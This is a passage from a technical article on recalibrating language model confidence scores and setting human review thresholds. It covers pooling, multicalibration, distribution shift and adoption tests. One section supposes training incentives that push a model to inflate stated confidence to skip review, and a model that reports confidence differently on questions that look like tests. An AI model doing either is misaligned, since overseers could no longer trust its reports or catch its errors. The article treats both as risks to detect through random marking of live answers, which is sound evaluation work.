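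The derivation that Rafe and Das give for their weight n/(n + λ) suggests how to choose λ. A group's own estimate has variance σ²/n, and the common estimate has some bias b. If the common estimate's variance is negligible, the mean squared error of the weighted estimate is lowest when λ = σ²/b². At an accuracy of 0.9, σ² is 0.09. Using the standard deviation of Beta(18, 2), 0.065, as the typical bias gives a λ of about 21, close to the 20 answers that this prior is equivalent to.

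Suppose people mark 100 new maritime law answers and find 62 correct. A full patch changes the score from 0.75 to 0.62. The current score already has the weight of 40 answers, 20 from the prior and 20 from the first labels, so a reduced patch applies 100/140 of the correction and gives 0.66. Updating the hierarchical model with the new labels gives the same result, so a reduced patch adds nothing for a group that the model already includes.

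Patching is more useful for patterns that the hierarchical model leaves out, such as an interaction between dates and maritime law or a curve with the wrong shape. It is sensible to fit the hierarchical model on most of the labels and hold back the rest for checking, with extra answers from any group that needs its own guarantee. A patch is justified only where the gap between confidence and accuracy in the held-back answers is too large to be explained by chance. Testing many groups requires stronger evidence in each, and the Brier score should also improve on a final set of answers that neither step has used.

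For a single subject with a single score, Hoeffding's inequality requires 186 held-back labelled answers to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. The guarantee holds however badly the hierarchical model fits, provided that the new score is the share of those answers that are correct. It doesn't cover a compromise score such as 0.66, so the lawyer has to choose between the guarantee and the compromise's lower expected error. No published study appears to have tested this sequence on language model confidence.

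## When the questions, the model or its incentives change

A guarantee based on 186 marked maritime law answers holds only while later answers come from the same source. It can fail if people ask about familiar subjects in new proportions, if they ask about a subject with no marked answers, if the provider replaces the model, or if the model's stated confidence starts to depend on what people do with it.

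### A new mix of familiar subjects

Suppose a shipping firm joins the service, and maritime law grows from 20 in every 820 questions to half of all questions. History and mathematics take a quarter each. The model handles each subject as well as before, but its overall accuracy falls from 0.893 to

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75

A single correction fitted to the old mix would still give every answer a score of 0.893. Scores that matched accuracy within each subject still match it, because adding maritime law questions doesn't change the accuracy of the history answers. The accuracy of all answers with score p is a weighted average of each subject's accuracy at that score. If every subject's accuracy is p, the average is also p, whatever the weights.

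When groups overlap, the guarantee of multicalibration still holds after the mix of questions within a group changes only if the scores are also right in the combinations that make up the group. In the earlier variant with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, a score of 0.8 was multicalibrated for medicine and calculation but wrong by 0.1 in every combination of the two. If medical calculations replace some of the other medical questions, accuracy in medicine rises above 0.8 and the score is no longer calibrated for medicine.

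A tolerance that depends on a group's share of questions can also fail when that share changes. In the squared-error definition that Detommaso and colleagues use, the error in maritime law counted for only 0.0022, within a tolerance of 0.01. If maritime law becomes half of all questions, the same error counts for 0.3² × 0.5 = 0.045, which exceeds the tolerance. If shares may change, limiting the error in each group directly is safer.

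Partial pooling has a similar weakness. If the true accuracy in maritime law is 0.60, the pooled score of 0.75 added only 0.004 to the average gap under the old mix but adds 0.075 under the new one. The guarantee for the intervals still holds because it weights every subject equally, but most users now ask about a subject whose interval may miss the true accuracy.

Counting questions by subject shows whether the mix has changed, without needing labels. When group membership is uncertain, Dai and colleagues suggest weighting each answer's error by the probability that it belongs to the group, which gives a measure robust to changes in group shares. New labels then show whether the subjects themselves have changed. If each subject's table still matches the new labels, only the mix has changed. But if date questions grow from a quarter to half of history questions, accuracy in history drops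 from 0.95 to 0.90, and the history table will no longer match.

### Wider changes in the questions

Questions can also become longer, more technical or more often about dates, without any clear change in subject. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the chance of a correct answer to any given question stays the same. Let w(x) be how many times as common question x is after the change as before it. For a score f and outcome Y,

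average of (Y − f) on new questions = average of w(x) × (Y − f) on old questions

If the right-hand side is within α of zero, the average score on the new questions is within α of their accuracy. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use this to prepare for future changes. They choose a collection of plausible weights w and correct the scores until the right-hand side is small for every w in the collection. If the true weight is not in the collection, the error can grow by the average difference between the true weight and the closest one in the collection.

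This result needs only multiaccuracy, so it concerns average scores, but someone who uses a review threshold needs the scores to be right at each level. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration carries over to the new questions when its collection of functions can approximate w well. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to predictions and uncertainty estimates for populations that nobody has sampled yet.

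Kim and colleagues tested the idea by using data from one US health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another with a different make-up. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, missed the second rate by 1.1 percentage points, and multicalibration reduced that error to 0.5 points. The error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8 for people aged 18 to 24, but rose from 0.5 to 2.2 for those aged 75 and over.

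A second test, on voter turnout, exaggerated the differences between two samples. Multicalibration with linear functions kept the error low. A version with decision trees did well when the shift followed a tree but made considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula. The collection of functions used for multicalibration has to include something close to the shift that occurs.

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, apply the same reasoning to estimating how often a category occurs. The usual correction for a model judge assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere. They show that this assumption fails under covariate shift and that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of the multicalibrated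 estimate stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across US states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. They advise collecting labels that cover the main features on which future populations may differ.

A few labels for them are not enough. For the shipping firm, w is 20.5 in maritime law and 0.51 in the other two subjects, so the 20 labelled answers in maritime law carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, (Σw)² / Σw², the 820 labels are about as informative as 78 drawn from the new mix.

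### A subject without labels

The hierarchical model treats a new subject as one more draw from the common distribution. Under Beta(18, 2), the new subject's score is 0.9 and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 0.74 to 0.99. A real model also has to estimate the centre and spread of that distribution. Suppose G well-measured subjects have accuracies whose log-odds average m, with standard deviation d. If the log-odds are normally distributed and the priors are vague, the interval for a new subject is

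m ± t × d × √(1 + 1/G)

on the log-odds scale, where t comes from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 represents the new subject's own difference from the average, and 1/G the uncertainty about that average.

If we treat the three observed accuracies (0.95, 0.85 and 0.60) as exact, their log-odds are 2.94, 1.73 and 0.41, so m is 1.69 and d is 1.27. With only three subjects, t is 4.3 and the interval runs from 0.01 to more than 0.99. With 57 subjects that differ as much, t is 2.0 and the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.99. More labels in the old subjects would hardly narrow the interval, because the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from real variation between subjects.

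Even the wide interval depends on the assumption that the new subject resembles the earlier ones. The first few labels can help check this assumption. Under Beta(18, 2), the chance of four or more errors in the first ten answers is less than 4%, so that many errors would be a reason to doubt it.

Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration on a new subject. No old question covers that subject, so the weight w would have to be infinite. The answer to a question about aviation law that asks for a date would receive the correction for date questions, which may not suit aviation law.

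Another approach is to learn how corrections vary with a question's content. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) give the example of a diagnostic model that is calibrated on data from 20 hospitals and then used at a 21st. Their method finds the best correction for each known source of data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the correction from features of the input. They expect the method to work when the new source is close to the known ones or a mixture of them. On microscope images of cells from unseen experiments, one image classifier had an ECE of 0.26 before correction, 0.14 with a single correction and 0.05 with their method. On photographs of landmarks, their method reduced ECE only slightly compared with a single correction, from 0.108 to 0.098.

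In 2024, Li and colleagues applied a similar idea, called few-shot recalibration, to language models. A second language model reads about 20 unlabelled questions, such as those at the start of a user's session. For each of ten confidence thresholds, it predicts what share of the answers scoring above that threshold are correct. Li and colleagues trained the second model on 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled questions from different subjects, for example 80% biology and 20% history, and penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

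For Google's PaLM2-Large on MMLU, Li and colleagues used the predictions to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers should be correct. This worked for 85% of the test mixtures, compared with 64% for a threshold based on all subjects combined, but fewer correct answers passed it. The test mixtures came from the same 57 subjects as the training ones, so the result mainly applies to new mixes of familiar subjects. Li and colleagues also report good results on ten held-out combinations of language and genre, from a dataset with 150. The training data probably included the same languages and genres in other pairings, which makes these combinations easier than a new subject.

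### Borrowing a probe's judgement

A more recent method uses the model's answers to the new questions as well as the questions themselves. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, call it probe-anchored isotonic calibration, or PAIC. It has three steps:

1. Train a probe on labelled answers from known subjects. The probe is a separate predictor of correctness that can use richer information than the score, such as the model's internal states.
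2. Run the probe on unlabelled answers from the new subject.
3. Fit a rising step function from the original score to the probe's predictions.

After that, the service needs only the original score and the step function, so an expensive probe has to run only once.

If the model states 0.9 for every maritime law answer and the probe's predictions for those answers average 0.70, PAIC changes 0.9 to 0.70. If the true accuracy is 0.60, the remaining error adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score. Only the probe's average at each score affects the result, so the probe doesn't need to separate right answers from wrong ones. Dey and colleagues prove that PAIC's Brier score exceeds that of the best rising curve by at most (b + √u)², where b is the typical size of the probe's average error at each score and u is the error from fitting the curve to a finite sample.

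Dey and colleagues illustrated this with three artificial probes, each with an overall excess squared error of 0.0064. Where the errors cancelled at each score, the corrected scores had almost no excess error. The third probe was too high by 0.08 everywhere, and its corrected scores kept the full excess. More unlabelled answers can't remove such an offset. They also prove that no method that only remaps the score can rule it out without labels from the new population.

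The tests of PAIC used two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and changed the difficulty, task or subject. PAIC used 500 labelled questions from the old population and 500 unlabelled ones from the new. Its Brier-type error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of a rising curve fitted to the old labels. The probe's own predictions were even better in all six settings, so a service that can run the probe on every answer has less reason to use PAIC. The starting scores came from token probabilities, and the gains may be smaller for a model whose stated confidence is nearly always 0.9.

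Error can also fall on average but rise in one subject. When Dey and colleagues adapted a learned score for Llama to harder mathematics problems, the overall error was 0.0055 lower than with the curve from old labels, but the error in prealgebra was 0.0046 higher than with PAIC fitted to the old problems. They therefore use fresh labels to decide whether to adopt a correction and to look for errors that remain after it.

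### A new version of the model

A new version of the model can give different answers and state its confidence differently, so neither method's guarantee applies to it. The old labels record only whether the old version's answers were correct, but people can reuse the questions and reference answers to mark the new version's answers.

Even successive models from one developer can use the confidence scale very differently. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked several models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so Kumaran had to exclude its numeric scores from the analysis. The scores from Gemma 3 27B varied enough to keep. Nearly all Gemma 4 answers would fall at the top end of a curve fitted to Gemma 3, where the log-odds of the score are infinite unless the score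 is capped. Methods for adapting scores may not transfer between models either. On the harder mathematics problems, PAIC did better than the curve from old labels for Llama but slightly worse for Qwen.

There is one case in which the correction is simple. Suppose the new version is more accurate, but its scores for correct answers have the same distribution as before, and so do its scores for incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, every calibrated score then needs the same shift in log-odds:

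log-odds of new accuracy − log-odds of old accuracy

If accuracy in mathematics rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the log-odds shift is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, and an old score of 0.70 becomes 0.89. If accuracy in history does not change, its scores need no shift, so one correction for both subjects would be wrong. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports this pattern in data about people, where the difference in bias between groups grew for every method tested when outcome rates changed after training.

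A hierarchical model can use the old labels as evidence about the new version, but it has to discount them. Suppose the new version gets 95 of 100 mathematics questions right. Counting the 400 old labels in full gives a score of 0.87, counting each as a tenth of a label gives 0.92, and ignoring them gives 0.94. The subjects with the most old labels are the slowest to adjust. Multicalibration has no built-in way to discount old labels, so it is safest to rerun it on the new version's answers.

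A hosted model may also change without notice. Regularly asking it a fixed set of questions can reveal this, if the comparison allows for normal variation. Individual scores changed between Cacioli's two runs of GLM-5, so a shift in the overall distribution is better evidence of a changed model than a shift in any single score. Accuracy can change even if the distribution doesn't, and checking it requires newly marked answers.

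### Confidence that responds to its use

Once people use a confidence score to decide which answers to check, the score can affect how developers train the next model. Suppose training rewards a stated confidence s with 1 − (s − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the true probability of being correct is p, the average reward is highest at s = p, and any other report lowers it by (s − p)². Now suppose answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 skip review, and training adds a bonus of 0.04 for them because users get their answers sooner. For any p between 0.7 and 0.9, reporting 0.9 then earns a higher average reward than reporting p, because the bonus is larger than the loss of (0.9 − p)².

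Training would push all these answers to 0.9. If their true probabilities are spread evenly over the range, they are right 80% of the time on average, but a correction learned before the change would still treat 0.9 as 90%. New labels could fix the average but could not recover the difference between an answer previously given 0.72 and one given 0.88, so discrimination would remain worse unless another signal replaced the lost information. Such a reward would favour this outcome, but how strongly real training has this effect is a separate question.

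Kumaran's experiments suggest that stated confidence has room to move in this way. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The first step did not mention the later decision. For each confidence measure, Kumaran compared two AUROCs, one for predicting the decision and one for predicting correctness. The results cover four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, on two benchmarks:

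| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Median amount by which AUROC for the decision was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, in verbal categories | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Stated, as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.02 |

The gap could appear even if stated confidence reflected only evidence of correctness. If the model withheld every answer below some confidence threshold, its confidence would predict very well whether it withheld an answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision to withhold, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. The main finding also held for four reasoning models on four benchmarks.

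Experiments on internal activations support this. In Gemma 4, Kumaran changed the model's later decisions by altering activations along a direction linked to stated confidence. In earlier work on Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations just after a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one, which lowered the stated confidence even though the question and answer stayed the same. The Gemma 4 results suggest that this signal reflects readiness to stand behind the answer as well as an evaluation of its quality.

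This suggests that training a model to be bolder or more cautious could change its stated confidence without changing its accuracy. It doesn't show that models adjust their confidence to avoid review, since the models didn't know about the later decision. Token probabilities may be a useful second signal where a provider exposes them.

A model may also state its confidence differently on questions that look likely to be checked. Suppose that when it states 0.9 confidence, it is right 90% of the time on questions that resemble tests and 75% of the time on the rest. If all the labels come from test-like questions, both methods will leave the score at 0.9, and more labels of the same kind will only make that score seem more certain. Evaluators can avoid this by marking a random sample of live answers, chosen after the model has given them, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which ones people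 will check. The marked answers then represent the others from the same period.

Random marking also reveals changes caused by training. If accuracy at a score of 0.9 falls to 0.8, marking about 85 randomly chosen answers with that score gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A growing number of scores just above the review threshold is an earlier warning and needs no labels.

### Calibration that keeps learning

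Online multicalibration doesn't assume that old answers represent new ones. For each question, an algorithm chooses a score, then learns whether the answer was correct and adjusts. The model's stated confidence is only one of the algorithm's inputs, so the calibration guarantee holds however that confidence relates to accuracy, even if the relationship changes. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an algorithm can stay calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses.

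The scores have to be partly random. Otherwise, an opponent could predict each score and make the answer wrong when the score was at least 0.5 and right when it was lower, so every score would be off by at least 0.5. In the version that Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) study in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, the opponent may know the probability of each possible score but not which one the algorithm draws.

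Multicalibration error is found by adding up the gaps between scores and outcomes at each score within a group, then taking the largest total across groups. An algorithm can keep this error to at most about T^(2/3) after T answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do better in general. This limit applies even with three non-overlapping groups, if membership can depend on the score. If there is a small, fixed number of groups and membership depends only on the question, running a separate algorithm for each combination of groups can match the best rate for ordinary calibration.

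Huang and colleagues' algorithm does better when the answers are more predictable. It starts with one score for everything and splits the scale more finely where it has used a score often enough. Without groups, the total error falls to about √T if accuracy is stable, and to about √(JT) if it is stable within each of J periods. Dividing by T gives the average error per answer:

| Answers marked | Worst case | Four stable periods | One stable period |
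|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With groups, the rate depends on how well the groups can describe the way accuracy varies.

These guarantees cover the whole sequence, so they guarantee little about today's answers. If a score of 0.9 goes with an accuracy of 0.8 for 500 answers and 1.0 for the next 500, the errors cancel and the total error at that score is zero. The guarantees are also weak for rare subjects. Among 10,000 answers in the original mix, about 244 concern maritime law. The worst-case bound allows a total error of about 464 in any group, so it would hold even if every maritime law score were completely wrong.

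The algorithm also needs the outcome of every answer, which defeats the purpose of a review threshold. If people mark only low-scoring answers, the algorithm cannot detect that the high scores have become too high. Marking a random 5% of all answers would avoid this, but 10,000 answers would then provide only 500 outcomes, and the worst-case average error would rise from about 0.05 to 0.13. A hierarchical model whose curves can drift from month to month may need fewer marked answers, because it assumes gradual change. A sudden change, such as an unannounced model update, would break that assumption.

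## Testing a recalibrated score and setting a review threshold

A recalibrated score is useful only once someone sets the threshold above which answers skip review. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to review an answer, which no calibration method can estimate.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a review costs 1 and always catches an error, and an accepted error costs L. If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it costs L(1 − p) on average. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

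L(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/L

If an error is 8 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.875. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who derived the optimal rule for when a classifier should reject a case instead of deciding it.

In the table, the observed accuracies stand in for the true ones:

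| Subject | Errors | Cost if accepted | Cost if reviewed | Stated confidence | Pooled score | Multicalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20 of 400 | 160 | 400 | 0.9 | 0.948 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 60 of 400 | 480 | 400 | 0.9 | 0.852 | 0.85 |
| Maritime law | 8 of 20 | 64 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The stated confidence of 0.9 is above the 0.875 threshold in every subject, so using it means accepting all 820 answers, at a cost of 704. Reviewing every answer would cost 820. The two recalibration methods give different confidences for maritime law, but both put maritime law and mathematics below the threshold and history above it. With either method, the reviews cost 420 and the errors in the accepted history answers cost 160, for a total of 580. A single correction for all subjects would save nothing, because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.893, which is still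 above the threshold.

Reviewing 400 mathematics answers accounts for 80 of the 124 saved, and reviewing only 20 maritime law answers accounts for the other 44. The saving in mathematics is also less certain. If the model's true accuracy there were 0.88, near the top of its interval, accepting the answers would cost 384, which is 16 less than reviewing them.

In maritime law, the methods would choose differently only if an error cost between 2.5 and 4 reviews. In the other two subjects their scores are nearly equal, so they would disagree only over narrow ranges of cost, where the two choices cost almost the same. At an error cost of 3, the threshold is 0.667, so the pooled score accepts the maritime law answers at a cost of 24, when reviewing them would cost 20. If the true accuracy were 0.75 instead, the multicalibrated score would send them to review at a cost of 20, when accepting them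 would cost 15. The wrong choice adds a cost of only 4 in the first case and 5 in the second. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains that a wrong score does harm only when the threshold lies between the score and the true rate. The harm per answer is then L, the cost of an error, times the distance from the threshold to the true rate.

Most of the remaining cost comes from poor discrimination. A score that picked out exactly the 88 wrong answers would bring the total down to 88. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Where the ranking is good, a threshold can save much more. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the model got 89 of 1,218 test questions wrong, and 64 of those errors were among its 243 least confident answers.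 At the costs above, reviewing those 243 answers lowers the total from 712 to 443. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%.

### What a review is worth

Real reviewers miss errors. If they catch a share d of them, a review prevents an average loss of only 8d(1 − p), and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(8d). At d = 0.8 the threshold is 0.844, so mathematics, at 0.85, is no longer worth reviewing. Reviewing it would cost 496 (400 for the reviews and 96 for the 12 missed errors), while accepting it without review would cost 480. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, therefore treats human review as part of the system under test. The share of cases sent to reviewers does not measure how well the reviewers handle them.

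If reviewers have time to check only 100 answers, they should start where a review saves most. With perfect checking, a maritime law review saves 8 × 0.4 − 1 = 2.2 and a mathematics review saves 0.2. If no available reviewer can correct a maritime law answer, its high error rate is no reason to review it first, though it may be a reason to withhold it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument in general and compares ranking by risk alone with ranking by what review can fix. When 20% of answers could be reviewed, the two nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on another, but this depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

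A growing queue raises the cost of each review. If delay raises it to 1.5, the threshold falls to 1 − 1.5/8 = 0.8125, and the model's mathematics answers should skip review until the queue shrinks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns such a policy while it runs, accounting for the costs of both expert review and waiting.

### When the interval matters

With a fixed cost per error, the expected cost of accepting an answer depends only on the posterior mean. The pooled score for maritime law is 0.75, so the cost rule gives the same decision whether the interval around that score is wide or narrow.

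A cap on the error rate can lead to a different decision from the cost rule. Suppose a firm accepts a subject only if there is at least a 95% probability that its error rate is below 10%. Under the Beta(18, 2) prior, history has a score of 0.948 and a probability above 99.9% of meeting the cap. A new subject with 20 correct answers out of 20 has a slightly higher score, 0.95, but only a 91% probability of meeting the cap. The cost rule accepts both subjects, but the cap accepts only history. Without the prior, a standard 95% bound would require 29 correct answers out of 29.

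The cap also has to apply to each subject separately. The combined error rate for accepted answers in history and mathematics is exactly 10%, but the rate in mathematics alone is 15%. However, stricter local limits leave more work for people. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system of several language models that acts only when a bound on its error for similar questions is within an error budget fixed in advance. On four datasets, it acted on 28% to 84% of questions, was right on 89% to 97% of those, and used 9% to 12% of its budget. Two methods that set thresholds from average performance acted on nearly every question and used 18% to 82% of the budget. They also stayed within the budget, but they don't guarantee this for any particular kind of question.

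The spread of the posterior also matters when the loss is not proportional to the number of errors, as when a client tolerates one mistake but leaves after three. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that risk-averse decision-makers often have such losses, and that ordinary calibration does not let them safely use predictions in place of outcomes.

### Whether to buy more labels

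More labels are worth collecting only if they might change the decision. Under the pooled posterior, there is a 2% probability that true accuracy in maritime law exceeds the 0.875 threshold. Knowing that accuracy exactly would save only about two reviews per 1,000 future maritime law answers on average. In mathematics, where the score is closer to the threshold, the probability is 9% and knowing the accuracy exactly would save about five.

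If an error cost 4 instead of 8, the threshold would be 0.75, equal to the pooled score for maritime law. Knowing the model's exact accuracy on maritime law would then save about 108 reviews per 1,000 answers. If each label cost as much as one review, 100 more labels would recover their cost after about 1,100 maritime law answers.

A stopping rule based only on precision can lead to a very different decision. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation once the credible interval (97% by default) is narrower than a chosen width. With a width of 0.05, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine tests and changed the measured scores by at most 0.022. But those evaluations ran each question ten times, so the savings include repeats that a labelling team would not have bought. Estimating an accuracy near 0.60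 to that width takes about 1,800 labels. At an error cost of 8, that many labels aren't needed to decide that maritime law should go to review, and the reviews will produce labels at no extra cost.

### What calibration promises a decision-maker

Gopalan and Hu give the basic guarantee that acting on a calibrated score as though it were the true probability leads to an average loss no higher than that of any other rule based on the score. Their example is a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet. This person should take the umbrella whenever a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain. If the score is miscalibrated and payoffs are between 0 and 1, the loss from trusting it is at most twice the ECE. For the choice between accepting and reviewing, the bound tightens to L times the ECE.

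The guarantee covers only rules based on that score. The single corrected score of 0.893 is calibrated over all answers, and accepting everything is the best policy for someone who sees nothing else, but it still costs 704. Multicalibration extends the guarantee to rules based on both the score and membership of a listed group, which is how it lowers the cost to 580. The guarantee does not cover rules that use unlisted groups. In the earlier example, all 20 history errors fell among the 100 questions about dates. The threshold is right for history on average, but reviewing the date questions would cost 100 and prevent losses of 160.

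Approximate multicalibration weakens the guarantee. Under the squared-error definition that Detommaso and colleagues use, trusting the scores gives a loss per answer at most 8√(α/P) higher than the best rule for a group with share P of all answers, where reviewing one answer counts as a loss of 1. At α = 0.001, this bound is 0.36 in mathematics and 1.62 in maritime law. The guarantee for maritime law is of very little use because the bound is larger than the loss from reviewing every answer.

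Small calibration errors can also change many decisions at once, because a slight change in a score near the threshold can reverse the decision. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that low calibration error on the measures common in machine learning does not guarantee low error for decisions.

One remedy is to make the scores unbiased over the cases in which a decision-maker takes each action, as Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) do in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*. For a review threshold, the average score must match the accuracy among accepted answers and, separately, among reviewed ones. Accepted answers are then right at least 87.5% of the time on average, so sending all of them to review would not lower the cost. Accepting all the reviewed answers would not lower it either. Noarov and colleagues extend the condition to listed groups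 and to many decision-makers with different costs. Like the online methods in the previous section, their algorithm needs the outcome of every answer, including accepted ones.

The condition involves only two averages per group. Under the bound that Manggala and colleagues use, bringing both averages to within 0.1 in each of 57 subjects takes about 48,000 labels, compared with 287,000 for ten bins per subject. However, the guarantee covers only the chosen threshold. *Panprediction* (2025) uses an intermediate condition called step calibration, which requires that, within each group, scores are unbiased among all answers at or below any given threshold. A firm could then change its estimate of what an error costs without recalibrating. The improved patching algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues corrects scores on the same kind of sets.

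Calibrated scores can also be used to predict a policy's cost. If the stated confidence of 0.9 were accurate, accepting all 820 answers would cost 820 × 0.1 × 8 = 656, but it costs 704. The multicalibrated scores predict a cost of 580 for their policy, which matches the actual cost. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) identify two main purposes of calibration, which are to predict losses accurately and to ensure that events happen as often as forecast. They prove that, under suitable definitions, the two coincide for outcomes that are simply right or wrong. A mismatch between predicted and actual cost is therefore a useful warning sign of miscalibration, and managers may find it easier to follow than ECE.

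### Error that a new score cannot remove

Dey and colleagues, whose PAIC method appeared in the previous section, built it as one part of a larger procedure called RADAR, for "repair, adopt, and diagnose after recalibration". RADAR splits the average squared error of a score into three parts:

squared error = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the uncertainty left after using all available information about the answer. Information hidden by the score is variation in accuracy among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the squared gap between each score and the accuracy of answers with that score. Changing the scores alone can remove only mapping error.

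In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 but is right on only 80%, and every error comes from confusing minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 and makes the score perfectly calibrated. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from hidden information, because anyone who checked for unit conversions could predict every error.

In the running example, the stated 0.9 has a squared error of 0.0959. Correcting the mapping error removes only 0.00005 of this, and knowing the subject removes another 0.0046. The remaining 0.0912 may come from noise or from information missing from both the score and the subject.

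Keeping answers in their original order can increase the error further. Suppose scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally common and have accuracies of 0, 1 and 0.5, respectively. The best correction that never reverses the order gives the last two groups 0.75 each. This adds 1/24 (about 0.04) to the mean squared error, even though the original score distinguished all three groups.

### Deciding whether to adopt a correction

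A new score can look better on a small test set by chance. Dey and colleagues guard against this with a bet. For each newly marked question, let D be the squared error of the new score minus that of the old one, and let B be the largest size D could have. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by

1 − s × D/B

after each question, so the stake grows when the new score does better. It averages the stakes for five values of s between 0.05 and 0.9. If the new score is no better than the old, the expected stake never exceeds 1, and the chance that it ends at 20 or more is at most 5%. Adopting the new score only at 20 therefore limits the risk of a useless change to 5%. With several candidates, the required stake is 20 times their number.

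Suppose 60% of newly marked maritime law answers are correct. When tested alone against the stated 0.9, a corrected score of 0.60 needs about 75 new labels to reach a stake of 20. The pooled score of 0.75 is worse than 0.60 but needs only about 35 labels, because a smaller change risks less on each question and the test checks only whether a change is an improvement, not whether it is the best one available. It would make sense to adopt 0.75 first and lower it as more labels come in.

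Dey and colleagues compared the bet with a standard test, the one-sided empirical Bernstein bound, across 47,400 ways of allocating stored answers to the comparison. The bet adopted a score with lower error on held-out questions in 42.95% of allocations, compared with 15.09% for the standard test. Neither made a false adoption by that measure. With 250 comparison questions, the rates were 66.73% and 16.81%, though different sample sizes used different datasets. The allocations reuse the same answers, so they are far from independent experiments.

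Of the predictors adopted through the bet, 99% used more information than the original score, such as the model's internal states, and simple corrections were rarely adopted. For a second score, which training had already improved, no procedure replaced the original in any of the 117,000 allocations. Those comparisons used small pools of 25 to 100 labels, and the possible gains from remapping the score were below 0.001. The 5% limit also depends on the team choosing the test and the number of labels before seeing any results.

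### Finding the errors that remain

RADAR's last step checks for patterns in the errors left after recalibration. It subtracts the score from the outcome for each question and tests whether these differences vary with chosen features, such as subject or answer length. It compares only answers to different questions, because several answers to one question often share a mistake and would make chance patterns look real.

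The choice of features determines what the audit can find. Dey and colleagues simulated two equally common groups with scores that were 0.10 too high in one and 0.10 too low in the other, so the errors cancelled at each score. With 500 answers, a test that used the groups detected the problem in 97% of trials, while a test that used only the score flagged a problem in about 5%, its normal false alarm rate. Small audits can miss smaller errors, so a clean result from one is only weak evidence that the scores are calibrated. When the errors were 0.05, the group test detected them in 13% of trials with 100 answers, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000.

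On real answers, a version of the audit that searched for groups found seven corrections worth making among 300 attempts, all based on answer length. In one group of 510 answers from a Qwen model, average confidence was 92% and accuracy was 1%. The researchers read 20 of the long answers and found that all had hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching a conclusion. A rule that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens catches almost the same group without any statistics. Neither a hierarchical model nor multicalibration would have corrected the confidence for this group, because no one had listed "unfinished answers" as a group.

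### Lower error without better decisions

Dey and colleagues also measured how their corrections affected review decisions. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 3B on 598 harder mathematics problems. Each accepted error counts as 1, and reviewers are assumed to be perfect. The verifier is a second pass in which the same model judges whether its answer is true.

| Score | Squared error | Cost per answer if a review costs 0.10 | Cost per answer if a review costs 0.25 |
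|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.260 |
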